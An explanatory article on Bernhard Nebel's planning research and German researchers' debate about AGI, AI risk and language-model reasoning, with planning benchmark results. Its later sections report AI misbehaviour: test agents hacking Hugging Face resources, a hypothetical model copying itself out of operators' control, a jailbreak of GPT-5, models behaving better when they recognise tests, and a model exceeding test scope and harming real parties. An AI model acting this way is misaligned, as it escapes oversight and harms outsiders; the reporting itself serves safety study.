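# Bernhard Nebel and the German debate on ChatGPT, AI hype and artificial general intelligence

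## Nebel's research and his public statements on AI

Bernhard Nebel, born in 1956, is a German computer scientist. He worked at the German Research Center for AI (DFKI) from 1989 to 1993 and was a professor at the University of Freiburg from 1996 to 2022, where he led the research group on the foundations of artificial intelligence. The university's *Prof. Dr. Bernhard Nebel* page lists his interests as robotics, AI planning, and knowledge representation and reasoning, which is the study of how to write facts down so that a program can draw conclusions from them. His group's robot football team, CS Freiburg, won three world titles between 1998 and 2001, which Academia Europaea's *Bernhard Nebel* lists among his honours. In 2019 the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computer science society, named him one of the ten formative figures in the history of German AI. A jury of 18 experts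 picked the ten from more than 80 nominees, according to DFKI's press release *Professor Wahlster als einer der 10 prägenden Köpfe der deutschen KI-Forschung ausgezeichnet* (2019).

Nebel retired as a professor on 1 April 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the public argument over language models began. Language models, such as those ChatGPT runs on, are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. He has continued to publish research, and the online bibliography *Bernhard Nebel* lists at least 219 papers between 1982 and 2025. The recent ones include work on multi-agent pathfinding, the problem of routing many robots through a network without collisions.

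### How automated planning works

Automated planning computes a sequence of actions that leads from a described starting state to a goal. It belongs to symbolic AI, the branch of AI that uses logic or search to draw conclusions from explicit facts and rules.

Suppose a robot has to take a box from room A to room B. The robot can be in either room, and the box can be in A, in B or in the robot's gripper, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 possible states. A programmer describes three actions, each with the conditions it requires and the change it makes. The robot can pick up the box if both are in the same room, move to the other room with whatever it is holding, and put down the box if it is holding it. If the robot and the box both start in A, the shortest plan is to pick up the box, move to B and put the box down, because the box has to leave the floor, change rooms and return to the floor, and each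 of those takes a separate action.

With six states, a planner can check them all. But if the robot can carry any number of boxes at once, each additional box triples the number of states. Ten boxes give 2 × 3^10 = 118,098 states, and twenty give almost seven billion. A useful planner has to find its plan by examining only a small fraction of them.

Nebel and his colleague Jörg Hoffmann worked on this problem with a planner called FF. According to the University of Freiburg group's news page, their paper on it won a prize in 2005 for the best article of the previous five years in a leading AI journal. FF estimates how far a state is from the goal by solving an easier version of the problem, in which actions never undo anything. If the gripper in the ten-box example can hold only one box at a time, the real task needs 39 actions, three for each box plus nine trips back. In the easier version,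 picking up a box does not fill the gripper, so the robot can pick up all ten, move once and put them all down, which takes 21 actions. This estimate is much too low, but it takes little computation and drops to 19 once the first box is in B, so the planner can use it to decide which states to look at next.

FF is not guaranteed to find the shortest plan. Any plan it returns will reach the goal if the description is correct, because the planner applies an action only where its conditions hold. If the door between the rooms is locked and the description omits this, the robot gets stuck at the second step.

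A language model given the same task in words produces the text that its training makes likely. It will probably plan correctly for one box. But predicting text does not in itself involve checking that the gripper is empty before the robot picks something up, so a plan that reads well can contain an impossible step even when the rooms are described perfectly. Testing is needed to find out how often this happens, and the rate has changed quickly from one generation of models to the next.

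### Public statements and open letters

Since ChatGPT appeared, AI researchers in Germany have argued in public about what current systems can do, how near artificial general intelligence is, whether AI could wipe out humanity, and which of its present harms matter most. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree on what that range includes, and one speaker at the Science Media Center's press briefing *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) objected that people were loosening the term to cover any system with many uses. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all or nearly all people.

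AI systems already do harm, for instance through false information, discrimination, fraud and cyberattacks. These present harms have often competed for attention with concerns about future AI. At an earlier Science Media Center briefing, *AGI und Alignment* (2023), the moderator recalled the complaint that talk of a vague future hid real problems such as biased systems, poor conditions for the people who label training data, and the market power of a few firms.

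A limited search found no dated statement by Nebel on any of these questions. It did not cover the archives of the broadcasters SWR and Deutschlandfunk, podcasts, or the lists of the Leopoldina, the German national academy of sciences, which elected him in 2009. He may have commented there or elsewhere.

The available work is academic work on ethics from before ChatGPT. In 2017 Nebel, Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen presented HERA, a software library for robots that have to make moral decisions, which appears in the University of Freiburg's *Felix Lindner Publikationen*. The library lets a robot judge an action by more than one ethical principle. For example, a utilitarian rule compares the overall consequences of actions, while the doctrine of double effect forbids harm as a means to a good end, so the two can give different verdicts on the same case. *Ethics of AI* (Lindner, Nebel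 and Müller, 2021), from the summer of that year, lists the readings for a university seminar, with topics that included whether machines can be moral agents and whether people can owe them moral consideration. The reading list is not a statement of Nebel's opinions, and HERA is a tool for applying principles that other people have chosen. Nebel also gave a Christmas lecture at Freiburg in December 2017, but the group's news page does not give its subject, and the recording is available only on the university's network.

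In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Its signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The letter excludes cruise missiles and drones for which people make all the targeting decisions, and it takes no position on AGI or human extinction.

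It is not clear whether Nebel signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016). The copy in Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots* names fewer than fifty of the 3,462 researchers who had signed, all among the better-known, including Gerhard Brewka of Leipzig and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Nebel is not on this short list, but his absence means very little. The letter's full list of signatories should settle the question.

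Nebel's position on the two well-known AI letters of 2023 is also uncertain, and it is unconfirmed whether he signed either. In March, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Someone could sign that letter out of concern about extinction, false information or lost jobs, or simply to give regulators time. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a narrower, single-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories accept that the risk is serious enough to work on, but do not commit to any probability, date or policy.

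## What other German AI researchers say about AGI and its dangers

Three press briefings by the Science Media Center, which connects journalists with scientists, show how the discussion among German AI researchers has changed since ChatGPT appeared. The first, *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), took place on 1 December, a day after the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release. The second followed on 13 August 2025, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5. The third, *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), took place on 25 August, when journalists were asking about AI agents that had got out of a test environment. An agent is a language model that has been given a task and tools to carry it out, such as internet access. Holger Hoos and Kristian Kersting each spoke at two of the three briefings, so their views can be compared over time.

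### How near AGI is depends on the definition

Hoos, professor of AI methods at RWTH Aachen, told the Science Media Center in August 2025 that AGI has to cover the full range of human intelligence, including emotional intelligence. He thought every existing system was very far from meeting that standard. He preferred to call a system with many uses "general purpose AI", and agreed that ChatGPT was heading in that direction. He considered this looser definition of AGI of little scientific use because it makes it much harder to deny that some form of AGI already exists.

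Kersting, professor of machine learning at TU Darmstadt, had described an equally demanding standard to the Science Media Center in December 2023. By his definition, an AGI must be able to do any task a person can, including physical ones. He remarked that ChatGPT still couldn't blow out a birthday candle and that teaching a machine to bake a pizza is harder than it sounds. He did not expect to see AGI, so defined, in his lifetime.

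Suppose a system passes every university exam and writes software for days without help, but can neither bake a pizza nor comfort a friend. Hoos and Kersting would both say that it is not AGI. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean general-purpose AI would say that AGI arrived some time ago. They could all agree about everything the system does and still disagree about how near AGI is.

*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a September 2025 briefing paper from Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network based at the engineering academy acatech, found no generally accepted definition of AGI and no test that would confirm it had been achieved. Researchers tend to stress flexible thinking, independent learning and applying knowledge to new problems, and some add consciousness. Companies stress performance and breadth of use, and the paper describes their definitions as mostly driven by marketing.

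Kersting also argued in 2023 that one version of AGI is impossible. In logic, some true statements cannot be proved, so no system could settle every question. This rules out an infallible machine, but not one that matches people, who face the same limit. In 2025, Hoos called the possibility of AGI a philosophical question, because the answer depends on whether people are themselves mechanisms of some kind. He would not be surprised if AGI were possible.

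The definition matters less for danger than for forecasts. A system needs no emotional intelligence to find a security hole in a hospital's network.

### What today's systems lack

In August 2025, Hoos gave logical reasoning as his main example of a missing ability, and he judged GPT-5 very poor at it compared with people. He used software to explain the problem to the Science Media Center. Programs should be correct, secure and efficient, and studies of the models before GPT-5 had found serious weaknesses in all three respects. As with plans, code that is statistically likely may still be wrong, and showing that it is correct takes rules of inference. Tests are not enough because a program that passes a thousand of them can still fail on the next input, whereas a proof covers every input.

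Other AI systems can produce such proofs. Hoos pointed out that manufacturers use these systems to check computer chips, including those GPT-5 needs, and that in this narrow field the systems are far better than good teams of people. He saw no way for language models to reach that level through more data, more computing power or gradual improvement. He also thought that matching people was too low a target, since people reason badly in well-documented ways.

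Michael Franke, a linguist at the University of Tübingen, used chess to describe a related gap at the same briefing. Researchers had trained a small language model on sequences of chess moves, and it learned to track the position and the legal moves. A human player needs two or three examples to learn how a newly invented piece moves, but Franke expected the model would need almost complete retraining. Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on the ethics of generative AI at the University of Stuttgart, doubted this. He thought large models might well pick up the new rule, because they had acquired the ability to learn from a few examples without anyone planning it. Franke had also cited GPT-5's weak result on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test the ability to learn a rule from a few examples, but newer models have since largely solved it.

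In an hpd interview of 29 September 2026, *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen*, the neuroscientist and computer scientist Christoph von der Malsburg argued that current AI cannot form abstractions by itself. A child sees at once that a stick figure is Grandma, because the brain represents both as parts in a certain arrangement and can match the two arrangements. Current AI, on his account, works with unstructured collections of features, so it needs huge numbers of examples prepared by people.

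Von der Malsburg uses the same matching to explain goals. He says a squirrel is born with a few abstract aims and can pursue them in a forest it has never seen because its brain maps the aim onto the situation. He defines intelligence as the successful pursuit of fixed goals in changing circumstances, and finds no such goals in today's systems. He proposes an AI that starts with very simple aims and matures through play, physical contact with its surroundings and human example, which would also make it part of human society. He expects this to require a revolution in the field, perhaps after a financial or regulatory crisis. His evidence includes driverless cars, which he said still could not cope with every situation after decades of work. A machine that falls short of this demanding standard can still be useful or dangerous.

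Andreas Hotho, professor of data science at the University of Würzburg, is less certain that a machine needs a body. Müller interviewed him in 2026 for the Gesellschaft für Informatik in *A New Phase, Not a Full Circle*. Hotho was astonished that models trained only to predict the next piece of text internally organise so much information about the world, and he thought this might be a kind of understanding. He noted that blind people understand the world without seeing it, so language alone could be enough, though he allowed that it may not be.

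Hotho proposes hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. Researchers had long struggled to make machines switch between strict rules and educated guesses, and he believes strong language models have made this easier. A model can also call an external program for the logical part of a task. He thinks language models are very unlikely to ever fully replace symbolic reasoning because they lose track when a problem contains too many relationships, though he added that people do too.

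This answers part of Hoos's objection. If a language model can pass a proof to a specialised program, it does not have to become good at proofs itself. Franke agreed in 2025 that such a combination could conceivably lead to AGI, but he expected no breakthrough within two or three years, partly because companies could earn good money by improving their existing products. Kersting argued similarly a month later in his signed statement for Plattform Lernende Systeme, saying that scaling alone will not lead to AGI and that researchers should combine deep learning with symbolic reasoning and cognitive science.

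Expectations have nevertheless shifted. In December 2023 Marcus Liwicki, of Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, told the Science Media Center that language models simply reproduce what they have read. He said that a model trained on enough mathematics exams can eventually do mathematics, but he did not count that as intelligence. By 2026 Hotho, also a sceptic about pure language models, was saying that they had solved mathematical problems in ways nobody had seen before.

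Ralf Möller, spokesperson of the Gesellschaft für Informatik's AI chapter, which has about 1,000 members, would prefer strong guarantees before companies release AI agents, but doubts that competition allows it. Müller (2026) interviewed him at the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI for *AI is more than just ChatGPT*. Academic researchers who study multi-agent systems traditionally design incentives and then prove that the agents will reach the intended goal, whereas companies, he said, write the agents, run them and see what happens. Such a proof would still depend on its assumptions. Möller regards regulation as an opportunity to get the systems right.

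### AGI as a distraction

Andreas Dengel, managing director of DFKI in Kaiserslautern, objects more to the attention that forecasts receive than to particular forecasts. He criticizes a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "we are now in the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer follow. In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, an opinion piece written no earlier than August 2026, Dengel calls this a long-term possibility. People still build better AI systems, which then help people build the next ones. He says AI still lacks continuous learning, causal thinking and a robust understanding of the world, and he notes that Altman was speaking before a planned stock market listing.

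Dengel's more important argument, which does not depend on his being right about the timing, is that efficiency, fairness, legality and sustainability are different goals that conflict. For example, a scheduling agent that maximises the number of operations in a hospital could keep postponing patients who need the longest ones. A more intelligent agent would do this more effectively. The choice between the goals is political, so Dengel wants AI to lay out the conflicts and likely consequences, and people or democratic institutions to decide. He accepts that AI already exceeds people in many respects, or soon will.

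In December 2023, Jessica Heesen, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, told the Science Media Center that OpenAI imagines a malicious superintelligence and conveniently supplies the tools against it, which she called a great marketing gag. She was referring to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. She objected that people disagree about values and that right-wing populists have human values too. She also dismissed as science fiction the scenario in which an AI told to end lung cancer kills everyone who could get it.

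A commercial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. Sceptics can have interests too. Kersting disclosed at the same briefing that he was an investor in the German AI company Aleph Alpha.

According to the Plattform Lernende Systeme paper, the nearer danger comes from people, because a few companies or states could use very capable AI to extend their power. In her signed statement there, Heesen described superintelligence as only an interesting thought experiment. The Göttingen philosopher Catrin Misselhorn thought it improbable that a superintelligence would want to destroy humanity. She was more concerned about the power that AI gives to a few, and about a lack of predictability and control, which she regards as built into AI. That second concern is very close to what researchers on loss of control study, though she rejects their most dramatic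 scenario.

Hotho told Müller that European researchers lack the computing power and access to find out what the leading companies' systems can do, and so cannot properly advise on regulation or defence. He works on SOOFI, a German project that has trained a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and then one with 120 billion. Even the second model is no longer large by the leading companies' standards.

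Some present harms are easier to measure. Anne Lauscher, professor of trustworthy AI at the University of Hamburg, told the Science Media Center in August 2026 that safety filters wrongly block a disproportionate number of requests that mention certain groups or use certain languages. A system that its makers rate as very safe can therefore be useless to the people making those requests. The leading models also still showed gender bias and worked less well for dialect speakers. Kersting asked whether this was getting worse or better, and whether the models were any more biased than society. Lauscher replied that she had not meant to suggest only the risks were growing.

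Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director at DFKI, would rather build what he calls "weak AI", systems with limited responsibilities whose results an expert can check. A program that recognises malignant tissue in an image does not need a complete understanding of the world. Müller's *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards* takes its title from Sonntag's main worry in 2026. Agents that plan and write code make cyberattacks easier, and regulation could allow time to develop defences and tests. Sonntag considered this close to the position of Stuart Russell, a US-based computer scientist who wants developers to show that their systems are safe. Sonntag therefore supports much the same policy as many people who worry about AGI, but he does not rely on AGI to justify it.

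### Rapid progress and loss of control

In December 2023 Hoos told the Science Media Center that research aimed at creating AGI should be banned, although in the same answer he agreed with Kersting that it was still a long way off. He compared the threat to an asteroid strike, which people should take seriously before they find an asteroid that will hit in three years. He feared extreme inequality if machines could do every job in a factory, and a loss of purpose for people who no longer had work. He saw no reason for progress to stop once AI reached the human level, and he thought an intelligent system might get around the safeguards built into it.

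Hoos modelled the ban on Germany's treatment of human cloning, which receives no public funding and offers no career. Kersting suggested that the existing ban on cloning might already cover AGI, though he wanted to hear what lawyers thought. The comparison is weakened by the dispute over how to define AGI. A cloned person is easy to recognise, but a company can keep improving a general-purpose product without ever declaring AGI as its aim.

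Kersting replied to the asteroid comparison that nobody gives asteroid strikes the same weight as climate change, whereas the open letters of 2023 had given AGI something like that weight. He feared that the subject was becoming a smokescreen. Hoos accepted that there were more urgent problems, such as manipulation of the elections due in 2024, for which existing AI would be enough. He wanted some researchers to study AGI risk, but did not want it to dominate public debate. In August 2025 he was still saying that AGI would be a catastrophe for society if it arrived "the day after tomorrow", because nobody had prepared for it.

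At the August 2025 briefing, Hagendorff came closest to expecting AGI from language models, but he gave no date. He told the Science Media Center that the disappointment over GPT-5 was a change of mood, and that machine intelligence had clearly kept improving over the previous three or four years. If that trend continued, he said, AI would eventually write much better code than people do. Agents might then build more intelligent agents, though he called this speculative and hardly observable yet.

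Some of Hagendorff's evidence for surprises came from his own group. The researchers trained a language model on false answers, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, and then asked it about itself. It described its behaviour as deceptive, although no training example had taught it to say so. Hagendorff took this as a sign of situational awareness. Franke would qualify any such claim, because behaviour that looks like awareness may be something else. The unplanned generalisation matters for predicting what a model will do, whichever of them is right.

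Hagendorff took a moderate view of the dangers. He used another AI system to prompt GPT-5 into giving forbidden answers, and obtained instructions for Molotov cocktails and methods of suicide, but he found the model very safe overall. He saw no need yet for the state to organise safety testing, because he thought the dangers were probably not large enough. He considered alignment a fairly successful technical enterprise so far, but said it was an open question whether it would still work after a sudden leap in intelligence.

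A year later, Möller told Müller that agents in an OpenAI security test had found their task too hard, looked for solutions elsewhere and hacked into resources on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Möller concluded that such systems follow their plans without considering whether an action harms anyone.

Jonas Geiping, who leads a safety research group at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, discussed these cases with the Science Media Center in August 2026. He described loss of control as a model with access to the internet and its own server copying itself to a rented computer, and its operators losing track of it. This had not happened, and he called it hypothetical, but also a question for the next year. Models from six months earlier could not have spent days or weeks searching for weaknesses, as the newer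 ones did.

Kersting, on the same panel, wanted neither euphoria nor alarmism. If a car in a crash test went through the wall and hit a spectator, he said, people would ask about the safety precautions rather than marvel at what the car could do. He also rejected Geiping's remark that the models had been motivated to solve their task, because motivation implies an interest of one's own. Geiping was willing to speak of instrumental goals instead, meaning steps that help complete a task, such as getting online to find the answers.

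Geiping's account suggests that both the models' abilities and the weak precautions were to blame, which matters more than the choice of word, since that changes little about the risk. A safer test environment was possible, but half a year earlier nobody had thought that a model could break out of the one in use. Precautions based on last year's models will keep failing in this way if abilities grow quickly. Geiping did not think developers could simply remove the problem through training, because the skill that gets a model past an unwanted obstacle also makes it useful. Lauscher thought the risk came from combining a capable model with the tools and tasks that people give it, and expected models to keep becoming more autonomous because companies see a way to make money from it.

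Von der Malsburg rejects extinction scenarios for a different reason. He told hpd that a fully intelligent AI would see that its existence depends on a world economy run by people, so it would not destroy them on purpose and would probably be clever enough not to do so by accident. His argument holds only as long as machines cannot run the economy themselves. It also assumes that the AI wants to keep existing, or needs to for some other aim, though in the same interview he advised against giving AI any will to preserve itself.

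The AI researcher Hans Uszkoreit appeared on the German talk show "Markus Lanz" on 20 October 2026. The topics were robots and AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, according to ZDF's *Markus Lanz vom 20. Oktober 2026* (2026). Uszkoreit described how fast AI was developing, and Lanz warned of the consequences, according to Express' *Als Expertin über „relativ katastrophale Untergangsszenarien“ durch die KI spricht* (2026). Uszkoreit's views on when AGI might arrive and on extinction are unconfirmed. Ewald (2026), in *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat*, reports that another guest, the writer Sascha Lobo, could hardly suppress his nausea at a warning by Bill Gates that AI could set off events killing up to a billion people.

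It is also unconfirmed which German professors signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in May 2023, and whether Frank Hutter of Freiburg was among them. The public list of signatories would settle this.

Möller wants agents to judge whether their actions harm society. Nebel's documented work overlaps with this discussion only in his HERA library, which addresses a version of that problem for robots. The library does not answer Heesen's question of whose values a machine should follow.

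## The evidence on reasoning, planning and risk

Evidence can help settle two of the disagreements among German researchers: whether language models can reason and plan, and whether warnings about extinction distract people from the harm that AI already does. The evidence on planning is clearer because a program can check whether a plan works.

### Planning tests

In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues began publishing *PlanBench*, a set of planning tasks for language models. Many of the tasks use Blocksworld, a standard exercise in which a hand rearranges blocks into given stacks. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. If block B is on block A and the goal is the reverse, the shortest plan has four actions: take B off A, put B on the table, pick up A and stack it on B. A plan that starts by picking up A breaks the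 rules because B is still on top of it.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM "pretty ineffective", although no task had more than five blocks and most needed eight actions or fewer. In a preliminary comparison, people scored 78%. The group's second paper under that title, published a few months later in 2023, reported a score of about 34% for GPT-4.

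The researchers also wrote a disguised version of Blocksworld, which kept the rules but gave the actions misleading names. Anyone working from the rules can still solve it. By September 2024 the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the undisguised tasks, but *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) found that such models still did poorly on the disguised ones, which suggested that they relied on familiar wording. OpenAI's newer model o1, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, did much better, though its results fell quickly as the plans got longer.

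Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, set a much harder test. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight areas from an international planning competition, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks. Each model received a formal description of the task and worked examples from two other areas, and had one attempt, without tools. A separate program checked every action in the plan. For comparison, the researchers gave the classical planner LAMA up to 30 minutes per task on a single processor core. LAMA's search relies partly on a version of the estimate that Nebel and Hoffmann developed for FF.

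GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and LAMA 204, but they often did well on different kinds of task. When an agent had to collect spanners and tighten nuts, GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks and LAMA solved 15. When the tasks involved coordinating several planetary rovers, LAMA solved 34 and GPT-5 solved 14.

The researchers then replaced every name with a random string. This makes no difference to LAMA, which never uses the meaning of a name, but GPT-5's score dropped to 152. In a 2026 revision, they added newer models and a stronger classical planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat that planner on the ordinary tasks and came within three tasks of it on the renamed ones.

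| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with disguised names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks when the names were disguised, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also solved only about 6% fewer, though it wrote much more intermediate reasoning to do so, so the difference between GPT-5 and Gemini may have more to do with how Google trains its models than with general progress. A drop does not in itself show that a model cannot reason, since people would also plan less well if "pick up" were called something like "xq7f".

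Some of the valid plans had more than 500 actions. A model that got each action right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a 500-action plan about 0.7% of the time (0.99^500). At 99.9% accuracy, it would succeed about 61% of the time. The models must therefore be very accurate at each step on the tasks they can solve, although long plans are often repetitive, which makes this easier.

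Language models can now plan, then, but they do not guarantee that their plans are valid. When LAMA fails, it returns no plan, whereas a language model can return an invalid plan that looks valid. Adding a checker that rejects invalid plans solves this problem, but Gemini 3.1 Pro would still leave 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved. A checker also cannot detect that a plan will fail because of something missing from the task description, such as a locked door. Classical planners cost far less to run and remain better at finding the shortest plan.

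### Unfamiliar games and new proofs

Planning tasks come with their rules written out, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game by playing it. In March, when the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

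GPT-6.2 Astra also reached 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The software around a model greatly affects its results, so these scores describe the whole system, not just the neural network.

Franke's small chess model is therefore a poor guide to today's largest models, as Hagendorff suspected in 2025. The results also pose a problem for von der Malsburg's position, since each new game changes the circumstances. However, they do not show that a model has goals of its own.

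Mathematics provides the best evidence against Liwicki's 2023 claim that language models simply reproduce what they have read. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, discusses them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The result concerns two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a table of numbers with the rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more terms, but shortcuts exist for computing the determinant, so the number of steps grows only moderately with the size of the table. The proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.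 No model could have copied the proof, because nobody had found one before.

Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules of logic. Hoos was right in 2025 that statistical likelihood cannot guarantee correctness, and here Lean provides the guarantee. But the model did the harder part, finding the proof, on a problem that experts had failed to solve for more than four decades. This combination is close to the hybrid AI that Hotho proposes. Where a checker exists, the lack of a built-in guarantee is now a much smaller limitation than it seemed in 2025.

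### Where models still guess

Lean can check mathematical proofs, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no equivalent tool for checking the answers. If a model lacks the information to answer when a law came into force or whether two drugs interact, its output should make that clear, but the output of some leading models often does not.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

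These rates differ from overall error rates, because a model that can answer nearly every question correctly could guess at most of the rest and still make fewer mistakes than a model that rarely guesses but can answer little. The range from 4% to 59% also suggests that predicting text does not inevitably lead to frequent guessing. For now, though, a model from the same family that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 will often make up an answer to a factual question, and the reader may be unable to tell.

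That leaves a good part of the sceptics' case intact. Language models can reason and plan, but their answers still need checking, and in many fields the checking is slow or has to be done by people. The tests also consist of games and proofs, so they don't cover Kersting's pizza example or the emotional intelligence that Hoos requires for AGI.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

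*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out the premises of the complaint that talk of a distant catastrophe is a smokescreen. According to this argument, talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and more investment in AI, and these effects draw attention away from the harm AI does today.

Each step is open to question. The paper's simpler explanation for the hype is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the worry. More investment would not necessarily distract from present harms either, and companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms by opposing regulation and recommending self-regulation, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

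*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". It argues for caring about both. It also appeals to the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a broken printer needs no plan, but the same chance of a reactor meltdown does. This principle is a good reason to investigate a risk, but it doesn't establish how likely the risk is. Any remote scenario can look important if it is terrible enough, so we still need some evidence that it could happen.

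The two kinds of harm may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing systems could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds AGI. For example, false information could weaken the response to a pandemic. On this view, reducing present harms would also help reduce existential risk.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, people saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned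 about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about one thing means worrying less about another. It does not show how they would react to years of such headlines, or whether their worries affect how they vote.

The experiments also do not cover institutions, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. They leave open what happens to funding, regulators' attention and the choice of experts. A survey participant can be very worried about two things at once, but money a ministry spends on one is not available for the other, and a parliamentary committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. Kersting's objection to the open letters of 2023 was largely about the weight that public debate gives to AGI. To test that, researchers would have to compare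 budgets, hearings and laws before and after the letters.

### Current evidence on catastrophic misalignment

How much attention the warnings deserve also depends on the size of the risk. Part of that risk comes from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk that such behaviour in Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised its rating to "low" for its models of July 2026.

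Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) justifies this rating on the grounds that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm secretly, that severe misalignment nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. The company also lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly as models grow, or models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and behave better in them.

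In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also came to think, from examples withheld from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

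The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. The conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about later ones, since a model that is safe mainly because it lacks ability becomes less safe as it improves.

A second review, for which Anthropic shared much more non-public data, examined whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If AI does speed up AI research, developers will have less time to replace safety arguments based on models' limited ability with ones based on working safeguards.

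There is already direct evidence that capable models can exceed their instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a routine test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, causing or risking unintended harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general releases, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use.

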